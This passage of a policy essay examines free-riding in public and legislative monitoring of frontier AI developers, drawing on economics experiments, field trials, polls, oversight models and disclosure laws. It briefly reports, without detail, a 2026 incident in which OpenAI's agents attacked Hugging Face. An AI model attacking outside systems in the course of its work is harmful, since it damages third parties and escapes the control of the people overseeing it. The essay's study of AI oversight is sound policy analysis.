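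The students who rarely bought clues usually voted anyway. Elbittar and colleagues suggest that this is because some people trust their hunches, even though the two options were equally likely to be right. They estimate that about 40 percent of students did so in three of their four conditions. Such a person declines the clue because she thinks she already knows the answer, not because she is free-riding, and would decline it even if nobody else could buy one. This supports Friedman's view of political ignorance more than Downs's. It also makes the ignorance more harmful, because her vote can cancel an informed one. In Cologne, 40 percent of uninformed members of the groups of seven voted although they could have abstained. Großer and Seebauer calculate that if they had all abstained, the share of right decisions would have risen from 66 to 74 percent.

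In a follow-up, *Standing versus Ad Hoc Committees with Costly Information Acquisition*, Seebauer and Großer (2017) found that permanent committees did even worse on average than reshuffled ones, although their members could reward each other for contributing. The permanent committees' results also varied much more. They attribute this to limited feedback about how much effort the other members had made. A permanent monitoring coalition could have the same trouble if its members can't see who has done the work.

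### Inviting citizens to watch

Monitoring a public project takes more effort than buying information with one click, as students in these experiments could. Citizens have to turn up, understand the accounts and perhaps accuse a neighbour. Benjamin Olken tested whether they would in *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), a trial in about 600 Indonesian villages that were each preparing to build a road with public money. Some villages learned in advance that government auditors were certain to inspect their project, compared with the usual chance of about 4 percent. Others received hundreds of invitations to the meetings where project officials had to account for their spending. After construction, engineers dug samples out of the roads to estimate their actual cost, which Olken compared with the official accounts.

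Making an audit certain reduced the share of spending that was missing by eight percentage points. Inviting villagers to take part in monitoring had little effect on average. It reduced missing wages but not missing materials, which may be a sign of free-riding. A labourer whose wages go missing bears the whole loss and has good reason to complain, while the loss from missing gravel is spread across everyone who uses the road. The comparison isn't a clean test, though, because a labourer also knows what he was paid, and nobody can tell how much gravel a road contains by walking on it. Olken also found that participation worked only where local elites had not captured the process, so some villagers may have stayed quiet out of fear or deference.

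A trial in Uganda seemed to show that citizens could do much more. In *Power to the People* (2009), Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson studied 50 rural health facilities. In half of the communities, residents received information about their clinic's performance, discussed it, and agreed with the staff on what to change and how to monitor the changes. A year later, deaths of children under five were about a third lower in these communities than in the others, and clinic use was higher.

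Pia Raffler, Daniel Posner and Doug Parkerson modelled a much larger trial on this one, with 376 health centres and more than 14,000 households. In *The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability* (2019), they report modest improvements in treatment quality and patient satisfaction, but no effect on child mortality or clinic use. They also found no evidence that citizens' monitoring caused the better treatment. The larger trial deserves more weight, because child deaths are rare enough that 25 treated communities can easily give a misleading estimate. It doesn't prove that the earlier result was wrong, since Ugandan health care had changed between the trials.

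Voters did not respond much to free information either. In the Metaketa I programme, independent teams coordinated seven randomised trials in six countries that gave voters non-partisan information about politicians' performance before an election. The teams agreed in advance how they would pool the results. Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019), in *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*, found no evidence overall that the information changed how people voted.

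If getting information were the main obstacle, giving it to people should have made a larger difference in Uganda and in the Metaketa elections. The results do not rule out free-riding at a later step, since a patient who has read her clinic's report can leave it to someone else to confront the nurse. But she may also stay quiet because she expects the nurse to ignore her, and a voter may care more about party or ethnicity than about the report she has received. Olken's trial comes closest to separating these explanations because it compares losses that fall on one person with losses that everybody shares.

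### When a town loses its newspaper

A local newspaper monitors the government for thousands of people, including many who never buy a copy. In *Financing dies in darkness?* (2020), Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy found that American local governments' borrowing costs rose by 5 to 11 basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, after their newspaper closed. On $100 million of bonds, this adds between $50,000 and $110,000 a year in interest. Closures were also associated with higher government wages, more government employees and higher tax revenues, which the researchers interpret as signs that governments became less efficient with less monitoring.

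Newspapers tend to close in places that are already in economic trouble, where lenders would charge more anyway. Gao, Lee and Murphy's tests suggest that local decline doesn't explain the result, but this is still weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The study also doesn't prove under-investment. The extra interest on $100 million might pay a reporter, but a reporter needs an editor, a lawyer and a way to reach readers, and those could cost more than the town would save. The study does show that a shared monitor can benefit people who never paid for it, since taxpayers bear the higher interest whether or not they subscribed.

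### From roads to training runs

The laboratory experiments used groups of at most thirteen people who all wanted the same outcome and knew what the clue cost and how accurate it was. People who want to learn about frontier AI disagree about what developers should do, and may not know which tests exist, what they cost or whether the results mean much. The participants' tendency to buy more information than self-interest would justify may well carry over to small groups of committed organisations, such as those considering funding a model evaluation together, but there is little reason to expect it in an electorate of millions.

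The finding about hunches probably transfers to AI more easily. The students in Elbittar and colleagues' experiment trusted their guesses about a question on which they had no evidence, and people have far more material for forming an opinion about AI without paying for a test. Someone who is sure that AI is harmless, or sure that it is not, may ignore a good report, and sharing the report's cost would not change that.

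Olken's villagers could walk along the road, talk to the labourers who built it and see whether the gravel trucks had arrived. The public can't observe a training run, the process in which a developer produces a model, in any comparable way because it happens on the company's own machines. If invitations accomplished so little with a road in plain view, public hearings alone are unlikely to reveal much about a model that nobody outside the company has used. Even in Indonesia, measuring the missing materials took engineers with digging tools. Those engineers didn't need the road builders' goodwill, whereas testers of unreleased AI models usually need the developer's.

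Audits that are certain to happen are the more promising idea to borrow, but they worked under particular conditions. The Indonesian auditors worked for the state, and the builders knew they were coming. A voluntary review whose timing and scope the developer can influence is a much weaker threat. Auditors also have to report honestly, and whether they do depends on who chooses and pays them, according to an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Olken's engineers could compare the money claimed with a physical road, but experts still disagree about how to measure whether an AI model is safe.

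Civil-society groups also differ from villagers in that their staff are paid to read documents and attend meetings, so the poor results of citizen monitoring apply more to the general public than to them. In this respect they are closer to newspapers, which monitor on behalf of people who have no time to do it themselves. Gao, Lee and Murphy could estimate the value of a newspaper because lenders price every town's debt, but there is no comparable market for estimating what the public would lose if an independent tester of AI models shut down.

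## Does the public know too little about frontier AI, and is free-riding the reason?

In the laboratory, students' purchases showed how much information they wanted at a given price. The closest substitute for knowledge about AI developers is opinion polling, and the most detailed polls are American. In these polls, nearly everyone has heard of AI and most people worry about it. The polls provide much less evidence about what people know, and hardly any about whether people stay ignorant because they expect others to learn instead.

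### What people have heard and what they know

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults how much they had heard or read about artificial intelligence (AI). Forty-eight percent answered "a lot", another 48 percent "a little" and 3 percent "nothing at all" (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). The share answering "a lot" had risen from 26 percent in December 2022 to 47 percent in June 2025. The 2025 and 2026 figures are not strictly comparable, because Pew dropped a short definition of AI from the question in 2026.

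Some groups hear far more about AI than others. Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans' lives* (2025) reports that in June 2025, 60 percent of people with postgraduate degrees had heard a lot about it, compared with 38 percent of those with a high school education or less. The share was 62 percent among adults under 30 and 32 percent among those 65 and over.

People can hear a lot about chatbots without learning anything about the companies that make them. When Pew asked in February what type of AI came to mind first, 29 percent mentioned chatbots and 8 percent mentioned robots or science fiction. Only 1 percent mentioned technology companies, and less than 0.5 percent mentioned AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

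Pew tested knowledge directly in *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (2023), asking 11,004 adults in December 2022 to identify the use of AI in six everyday settings, such as email and online shopping. Thirty percent got all six right. The quiz is almost four years old and covers only products. A test of whether people could monitor developers would need questions about, for example, whether a company must let outsiders test a model before releasing it.

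### Worry before and after the summer of 2026

Hearing more about AI has apparently not made the public as a whole more worried since 2023. For *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned. Fifty-two percent were more concerned, 9 percent were more excited and 37 percent were equally both. The concerned share jumped from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent by the summer of 2023 and has barely changed since. Over those last three years, the share who had heard a lot about AI rose from 33 to 48 percent.

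The June survey ended two weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Polls taken after the summer's incidents show almost no change on questions that pollsters had also asked before them. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that 55 percent of 1,397 adults told Quinnipiac University in mid-March that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from a year earlier. The figure was 53 percent in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. In February, 63 percent told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, 64 percent said in an Associated Press-NORC poll that it was developing too fast, according to *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). These last two questions were worded differently, and 16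 percent of Pew's respondents chose "not sure".

The incidents may have changed worries that these questions don't capture. In September, 73 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026) reported in October that 73 percent of those polled saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction. A single poll can't show whether the summer's events changed these worries. Worry about jobs has risen more clearly, though nothing ties the rise to the attack. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that the share of workers who fear that technology could make their job obsolete grew from 20 to 27 percent in a year.

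People can also worry about AI and vote on something else. The economy, healthcare and the Iran war were American voters' top priorities shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). AI looks more urgent in polls that are only about AI. About 80 percent of respondents told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but they didn't have to rank AI against other concerns, such as healthcare costs.

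AI does enter politics where it affects people directly. The Los Angeles Times reports that data centres have become prominent in major election races, and in Quinnipiac's March poll 65 percent opposed building one in their own community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. Somebody who lives beside a proposed data centre bears much of the loss, like the Indonesian labourers whose wages went missing, and a few objections may be enough to sway the local council. By contrast, an undisclosed flaw in a developer's safety tests affects everybody a little, so nobody in particular has a reason to get involved.

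### Worried, but about the right things?

Public worry about AI shows neither that people are well informed nor that they are mistaken. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch et al., 2024) reports a survey of 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts about 18 risks. The voters thought the risks were more likely and more damaging than the experts did, and more of them wanted development to slow down. However, both groups considered existential risks, such as the collapse of civilisation, less likely than economic or ethical harms but worse if they happened.

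Gruetzemacher and colleagues could not tell whether the voters worried too much or the experts too little, perhaps because experts have reasons to play down dangers their own work might create. The expert sample was also small, with only 120 volunteers from 8,000 invitations to researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Both groups answered before the systems and incidents of 2026, so the gap may have changed.

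Whether the public knows too little depends on what it would do with more knowledge. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent already supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Further reading about AI risk would hardly change that number. A voter who wants such standards needs to know which candidates would impose them, and whether a company that claims to meet them does. Identifying those candidates is already a problem. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that in the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted Democrats to do a better job on AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans and 39 percent trusted neither party. If the public is missing something valuable, it is more likely to be specific facts about developers and candidates than general awareness of AI.

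### An hour of argument at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public talk at Harvard University by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and took questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how 89 of the attendees answered identical anonymous surveys before and after the event.

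The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Attendees chose one of seven ranges. The median answer moved from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, and the average, taking the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people did not move at all. Those who did were mainly the ones who had heard least about the subject:

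| Heard about the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Kept it | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining attendee had heard nothing before. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their minds, so the fall in the last row may be due to chance.

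The audience was unusual. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the probability at 5 percent, although that question did not assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. Before the talk, 93 percent of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of voters in a national poll in July 2023. After the talk, 96 percent agreed. The study had no comparison group, some attendees may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and the speaker is one of the study's two authors.

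The surveys contained no factual questions, so they cannot show whether the newcomers learned anything or were simply persuaded. Confidence did rise, by 0.8 on a five-point scale among people who had heard only a little, compared with 0.3 among all respondents.

The talk gave attendees an hour of organised argument but no more influence over AI policy than they had before, so who came is relevant to free-riding. Nearly half had already heard a great deal about the subject or called themselves experts, and only 16 of the 89 had heard little or nothing. If other talks attract similar audiences, making learning easier in this way mostly helps people who would have learned anyway.

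### What else could keep people uninformed

A person who free-rides on information would learn if more depended on her. Other explanations for the same ignorance predict different reactions:

| Why she knows little | If her influence rises | If learning gets cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves the learning to others | She learns more | She learns more, unless she expects others to do it for her |
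| Other issues matter more to her | She learns about those issues first | Little changes |
| She distrusts the sources | Little changes until she finds a source she believes | Little changes, unless the cheaper source is one she trusts |
| She follows her party | Little changes while her party's position is clear | Little changes |
| The information is secret | She can demand disclosure, but has nothing to study | Nothing changes |

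Some evidence supports low interest as an explanation. In February, 60 percent of people who don't use chatbots told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason, while 29 percent said the same about not knowing how. People might be more interested in a company's safety record than in its product, but the answers suggest that easier access alone would not change many of their minds. Low interest can also make free-riding worse, because someone with little at stake needs a great deal of influence for an evening of reading to be worthwhile.

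Distrust of AI companies and their regulators is widespread. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 67 percent of respondents had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. Three-quarters of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A person who believes neither the companies nor the regulators may see no point in reading a safety report. But she may be more eager than a trusting person to see an independent test, so distrust doesn't necessarily reduce demand for information.

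Party loyalty affects what people think of regulators. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of Republicans who lacked confidence in government regulation of AI fell from 70 to 61 percent between August 2024 and February 2026, while the share of Democrats rose by 20 points to 74 percent. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican during that period. Some people may have taken their view from their party, but others could have noticed that policy had changed. The parties are less polarised on the speed of development. AP-NORC found that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 people in mid-September, found that views of AI did not closely follow partisanship.

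Secrecy is hard to detect in a survey, because people seldom know what they have not been told. Secrecy certainly explains part of the public's ignorance about models that developers use only in-house, since California's and New York's quarterly summaries of those models' risks are confidential.

None of these polls varied how much influence people had or how much effort learning took, so they cannot distinguish between the explanations. Attention could have grown since 2022 because learning became easier, because people became more interested, or because they could no longer avoid hearing about AI.

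### When one person's voice counts for more

A citizens' assembly comes closer to a proper test. Organisers select members of the public by lot, brief them, let them question experts, usually pay them, and ask for recommendations. A deliberative poll is similar, but the organisers ask each member's opinion before and after the discussions. If everybody guesses, one vote is about 100 times as likely to decide the outcome in an assembly of 101 people as in an electorate of a million. Members should therefore free-ride less, provided that somebody acts on the result.

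In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held such a poll on AI chatbots with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. After the discussions, majorities in every country thought that AI had had a positive impact. Most participants also accepted chatbots that behave like humans or draw on a user's past conversations, as long as users know about it. The participants gave informed opinions on how chatbots should behave, but they did not have to judge a developer's safety tests. Meta also sells chatbots, so it had an interest in the topic.

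Even an assembly on those tests would leave the cause unclear. Its members have more influence than voters, but they also receive money, free lessons and the company of people who expect them to contribute. A member who learns a lot might be responding to any of these. Markus Prior and Arthur Lupia isolated the effects of money and time in *Money, Time, and Political Knowledge* (2008), a survey experiment on American politics. They offered some respondents a dollar for each correct answer and gave others a day to find the answers, and both groups answered more questions correctly. Some ignorance about politics therefore responds to small incentives, as Downs would expect. Distrust or party loyalty alone would not explain this. To test the same thing for AI, organisers could tell some assemblies that their recommendations would be binding and others that they would be advisory, keep everything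 else the same, and quiz the members on the developers' published reports.

### Do AI assistants make learning cheaper?

An AI assistant can summarise a long safety report in seconds and explain its terms. In Martinelli's model this could matter a great deal, because elections go well when the first bit of learning takes almost no effort. Pew's February survey found that 60 percent of adults read the AI summaries above search results. Among chatbot users, 58 percent think chatbots make them better informed and 10 percent think they make them less informed, though these are self-assessments. Fewer adults use AI for politics so far. According to Pointer, about 21 percent use or plan to use it for information about a candidate or ballot issue.

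The worry is that people who let an assistant do their reading lose the ability to notice when it is wrong. In ABC News' poll, 62 percent saw a high risk of people becoming unable to make their own decisions without AI. Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, turns this worry into an economic model, marked as preliminary, in which a person's unaided ability to reason and check claims is a stock that she can build up or run down. If k is her ability today, then

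k next period = (1 − δ) × k + ℓ(1 − a) + ν × x.

Here δ is the share of her ability that fades each period, and a is the share of difficult thinking that she hands to AI. She learns ℓ(1 − a) by doing the rest herself, and deliberate practice x adds ν × x. In Meng's simulations, δ is 4 percent, so someone who hands all her difficult thinking to AI and never practises loses a third of her ability in ten periods.

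Society's capacity to catch AI errors is a public good because it depends on everyone's combined ability. A person who stops checking claims considers her own loss, but not the loss to others who relied on people like her to spot mistakes. In Meng's model, people therefore outsource more of their thinking to AI than would be best for everyone, and Meng proposes a tax on such use. People here free-ride on others' ability to check information, whereas in earlier models they free-rode on the information itself.

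In the model, people also might not notice the problem, because they judge the risk of AI failure by how often they have recently seen AI fail. Someone who starts with an estimate of 30 percent and lowers it by a tenth after each period without a failure will put the risk at about 10 percent after ten such periods. As her estimate falls, she relies on AI more, and the true risk goes up.

These conclusions follow from Meng's assumptions, which the paper doesn't test against data. Meng assumes that handing work to AI erodes people's skills, and acknowledges leaving out the possibility that AI improves them. In the model, someone who uses AI as a tutor, or to check her own reasoning, counts as not outsourcing at all. Meng cites an experiment at the Boston Consulting Group in which heavy users of AI did worse on problems beyond the AI's abilities. That is evidence of overreliance during a task,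 but it doesn't show that the users' own abilities had declined.

Using AI assistants to monitor the companies that make them creates another problem. In Pew's February survey, 44 percent of adults used ChatGPT, so many people who want to know whether OpenAI tests its agents properly may ask OpenAI's own product. Even an unbiased assistant can only draw on what developers and testers have published. People who rely on the same assistant also make the same mistakes. If it is right 90 percent of the time, a majority that follows it is also right 90 percent of the time. A majority vote among 1,001 people who each learned independently would be right more often, even if each person was right only 53 percent of the time.

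## Do legislators leave the learning to others?

Few voters will read a developer's safety report, but voters elect legislators who could read it for them. A legislator has far more reason to do so than a voter, because her vote is much more likely to decide the outcome. Legislators also have staff and can summon executives for questioning. But a legislator who studies AI shares the benefit with all her colleagues, while she alone gives up time for constituents, fundraising and other bills. She may therefore free-ride on better-informed colleagues, government agencies, lobbyists or other states.

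### Why a committee would bother

Legislatures divide the work among committees, whose members are supposed to know their subject better than other legislators do. Once a committee has worked out what a bill would do, everyone who votes on it can benefit, so expertise is a public good inside the chamber. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, asked what would make a committee willing to provide it. In their model, nobody knows at first what a policy will lead to, but a committee can do the work to find out before it proposes a bill. The rest of the chamber sees whether the committee has done this work, but not what it found.

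Suppose an AI committee wants somewhat stricter rules than the full chamber. If the chamber can amend the bill freely, it will try to infer from the proposal how dangerous AI is and then write the law it prefers. The committee therefore has a reason to exaggerate the danger, so the chamber has a reason to discount what the committee says. The chamber ends up voting with little information. Since the committee would gain little from expertise, it often doesn't acquire any.

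If the chamber can only accept the bill or keep the existing law, expertise gives the committee more influence. The new law may be stricter than the chamber would like, but the chamber can still be better off because the law is better informed. Gilligan and Krehbiel find that the chamber benefits from giving up amendments unless the committee wants something very different from what the chamber wants or expertise is too hard to acquire. The US House did begin to restrict amendments more often in the late nineteenth century, although Speakers who wanted control over the chamber had their own reasons for doing so.

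Congress has no standing committee on AI. In 2024 the House set up a bipartisan task force of 24 members, which published 89 recommendations that December. The task force could not send bills to the floor, so its members lacked the protected influence that rewards expertise in Gilligan and Krehbiel's model. They still did the work, perhaps out of interest in the subject or for the publicity.

### When two committees could look

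Several congressional committees can often investigate the same agency. *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard, 2009) shows that this can weaken oversight even if the committees want the same thing. In the model, two committees oversee an agency that knows more than they do about how efficiently it could work. Either committee can pay a cost C for an audit, which uncovers the truth with probability π, and both committees see the result.

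If the truth is worth v to each committee, a single audit is worth π × v to the committee that pays for it. A second audit is useful only if the first one fails, so to the committee that pays for it, it is worth

π × (1 − π) × v.

The other committee would benefit just as much from the second audit, but the one deciding whether to pay for it ignores this. As a result, more reliable audits can leave the two committees worse off. In this illustration, v is $100,000 and C is $20,000:

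| Chance that an audit succeeds | Value of a second audit to the committee paying for it | Number of audits | Combined gain after costs | Combined gain if both had audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $21,000 | 2 | $142,000 | $142,000 |
| 75% | $18,750 | 1 | $130,000 | $147,500 |

Gailmard also allows for benefits that only the auditing committee receives, such as press coverage of its efforts against waste. If the coverage were worth more than $1,250 to the second committee, it would pay for its own audit in the 75 percent case too. With other numbers, the committees do the efficient amount of oversight even without publicity, so the model doesn't imply that legislatures always neglect oversight.

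Publicity may make AI oversight uneven. Several committees might compete to question a chief executive after a widely reported incident, while none checks whether the company's last safety report left out a test.

### Waiting for the alarm

Legislators can also have a good reason not to inspect agencies themselves. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, contrasted police patrols, in which legislators routinely inspect an agency's work, with fire alarms, in which they act on complaints from others. To set up a fire alarm, legislators write reporting duties, advisory bodies and complaint procedures into law, and leave it to people with a stake in the matter to look for problems. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) cites the political scientist Morris Fiorina's point that voters rarely reward legislators' oversight work, and adds that fire alarms attract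 headlines. With fire alarms in place, a Congress that seldom inspects anything may still learn about many of the problems that matter to its voters.

This only works if somebody can see the problem and is free to report it. Hugging Face could do both when OpenAI's agents attacked it. If a developer skips a safety test on a model it uses only in-house, the only witnesses are its staff, who may have signed confidentiality agreements or own shares in the company.

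In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's equity, and it dropped the terms. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks.

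McCubbins and Schwartz were also writing about government agencies, whose procedures and budgets Congress controls. Legislators have less control over a private company, which need not report to them regularly unless a law requires it.

### Lobbyists who do the homework

A legislator who hears an alarm must still understand the problem well enough to challenge the people responsible. Lobbyists often help. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) describes lobbying as a grant of information and labour to legislators who already agree with the lobbyist. The lobbyist drafts a letter or analyses a proposal, so the legislator can do more of what she already wanted to do.

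This explains why lobbyists spend most of their time with allies, whose minds they don't need to change, and why legislators make time for think tanks that give them no campaign money. Hall and Deardorff doubt that most lobbyists are buying votes, partly because the sums are so small. In one study they cite, farm groups supposedly bought votes with a $180 increase in contributions during debate on a 1985 bill.

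Hall and Miler (2008) tested this theory in *What Happens After the Alarm?*, using a 1997 dispute about stricter American limits on smog and soot. Interviews with lobbyists indicated that lobbyists concentrated on friendly legislators, and that the legislators they helped intervened more. This worked for both public-interest groups and industry, but industry had an advantage that its campaign contributions did not explain. The evidence comes from a single dispute, and lobbyists may have chosen to help allies who were going to act anyway.

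A legislator can therefore be well informed without doing much research herself, but what she learns depends on who can afford to help her. According to OpenSecrets, a non-profit that tracks political money, 648 organisations lobbied the US government on AI in 2024, up from 458 in 2023. OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 to $1.76 million between those years. If Olson's argument about large groups is right, industry should have an advantage, because a few companies each have a great deal at stake.

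People worried about AI also subsidise the work of Congress. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, has supported the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays for fellows with technical knowledge to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. *Politico* reported in 2023 that critics saw this as a way for one foundation to shape AI policy. Hall and Deardorff's theory suggests a less sinister interpretation, that the fellows let offices already interested in AI do more about it. But even if the grants changed nobody's mind, they affected which issues had well-prepared advocates.

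Far more money goes into elections. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour lighter regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger safety rules. A frontier developer is therefore a major funder of the side that wants more regulation, so the divide is not simply between industry and its critics.

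These sums are also evidence that groups will pay for shared political goals when they care enough about them. A donor may have enough at stake in legislation to make contributing worthwhile even if others free-ride. But legislators rarely learn how to judge a safety test from advertisements for or against candidates.

### What legislators and their staff know

Most of the evidence about legislators' knowledge comes from asking people how well informed they feel. In a 2017 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that advises congressional offices, 83 percent of senior staff thought it very important for staff to have the knowledge and skills to support members, but only 15 percent were very satisfied that they did. Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed American local officials in 2022 and 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance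 of AI* (2025), and many officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Neither survey tested what respondents knew about frontier developers, and neither shows whether officials were waiting for others to learn or had too much else to do.

Congress used to have a shared source of technical expertise. It founded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to write reports for its committees, and by the 1990s the office cost about $20 million a year. In 1995 a new Republican majority looking for savings stopped funding it. Some critics thought its reports came too slowly to be useful for legislation. Its supporters credited a single study of plans to replace the Social Security Administration's computers with saving $368 million, more than 15 times the office's annual budget.

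Members of Congress have tried several times to revive the office. In 2019 the House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million to do so, but Congress did not enact the funding. That year the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, expanded its own science and technology team. LegBranch's *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office?* discusses a similar proposal by Elaine Kamarck, a scholar of government, for a permanent office that would look for problems across the government before anyone raised an alarm. Kamarck also documents that the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions, has lost staff and funding.

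The closure is poor evidence of free-riding among legislators, even if it was a mistake. A single vote could fund the office for all members out of taxes, so they did not each decide whether to contribute. Free-riding among voters explains the closure better. If few voters notice whether Congress is well informed, a member who defends its research budget gets little credit at the next election. The majority may also have thought that universities, think tanks and lobbyists already provided enough advice, or that the office favoured policies it opposed.

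### Governments that test models themselves

The two best-known government testing bodies have very different budgets. The UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests models before and after release, and can award over £15 million in research grants. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) will receive about $10 million in 2026, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That is roughly a ninth of the British institute's funding, and half of what Anthropic gave Public First Action in a single donation. The US government spends more than this in total, because other agencies also study AI.

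Anthropic gave the British institute access to Mythos in April 2026, while withholding the model from the public because it could find weaknesses in computer networks. No other government organisation outside the United States received it for safety testing. News Times reports that the institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and that security experts cited them widely. Because the findings were public, people who paid no British taxes could use them too.

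But the institute says its work with companies gives it privileged access to how they develop their systems. Some of what it learns may therefore remain a club good, which gives the British government a reason to pay even if other countries don't.

The United States is home to most of the best-known frontier developers and has a much larger economy than Britain, so its smaller testing budget could look like free-riding on British work. The case would be stronger if American spending fell when Britain spent more, or rose when Britain published less. Without such a pattern, the gap could equally mean that the US government values this kind of testing less.

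In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) made an early case for this kind of public investment. Clark was then working at Anthropic, which he had co-founded. They pointed to *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study in which two researchers found that commercial face-analysis systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found large differences between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such tests continuously, with staff who could help legislators use the results.

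They predicted that if governments failed to do this, companies would release harmful systems that governments had no tools to deal with. Policymakers would be surprised by new products and legislate in a hurry, and private interests would fund measurement that served them instead of the public.

The EU's AI Act is the clearest example in favour of the second prediction. The European Commission's April 2021 draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and negotiators spent part of the following year deciding how to regulate the models behind such products. This suggests that they were surprised, but the law took more than two years to negotiate, so it was hardly a rushed response.

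On the third prediction, OpenAI did pay for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems written for the research organisation Epoch AI. But other companies and researchers also learn from the results, so private funding doesn't prove that the measurement serves only private interests. None of the predictions can be fully tested, because they assumed that governments would not adopt the proposal, and Britain and several other countries have since adopted parts of it.

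Whittlestone and Clark's proposal was too modest in one respect, because they expected governments to examine only what an ordinary customer could obtain. With only that access, the British institute could not have tested Mythos before its release, and officials would learn nothing directly about models that companies keep for their own staff.

### Making developers pay for the information

A developer that has tested its model can report the results for far less than an outsider would spend reproducing them. A disclosure law therefore shifts the cost of producing this information from outsiders, who might each free-ride on the others, to the developer. Legislators have to pass the law only once, and after that no charity or voter needs to pay for the basic facts.

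California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and to summarise their assessments of those risks when they release a new frontier model. They may remove trade secrets from these documents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission request documents and further information from companies that provide general-purpose models. If these are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. From August 2026, it can fine a company that fails to comply up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

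These laws provide for both kinds of oversight that McCubbins and Schwartz describe. The Commission can act as a police patrol, and an EU panel of independent scientists can alert it when they suspect that a model poses a serious risk across the Union. The power to request information reduces the need for expertise but doesn't remove it, because someone in the Commission still has to know which documents to ask for.

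California's SB 53 also prohibits developers from punishing certain employees who report serious dangers or violations of the law. It covers staff whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who comes across a problem in another team might have to rely on more general laws. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people in the company with the authority to deal with the problem, but does not list legislators or journalists.

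Starting in 2027, state officials will send California's legislators annual summaries of anonymised, combined information. Legislators may learn that an incident happened, but not at which company. This protects whistleblowers and trade secrets, but makes it harder for legislators to question the developer responsible. They will mostly have to rely on the officials who receive the original reports, and those officials can also free-ride if another state or the federal government seems likely to investigate.

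### Waiting for another state's results

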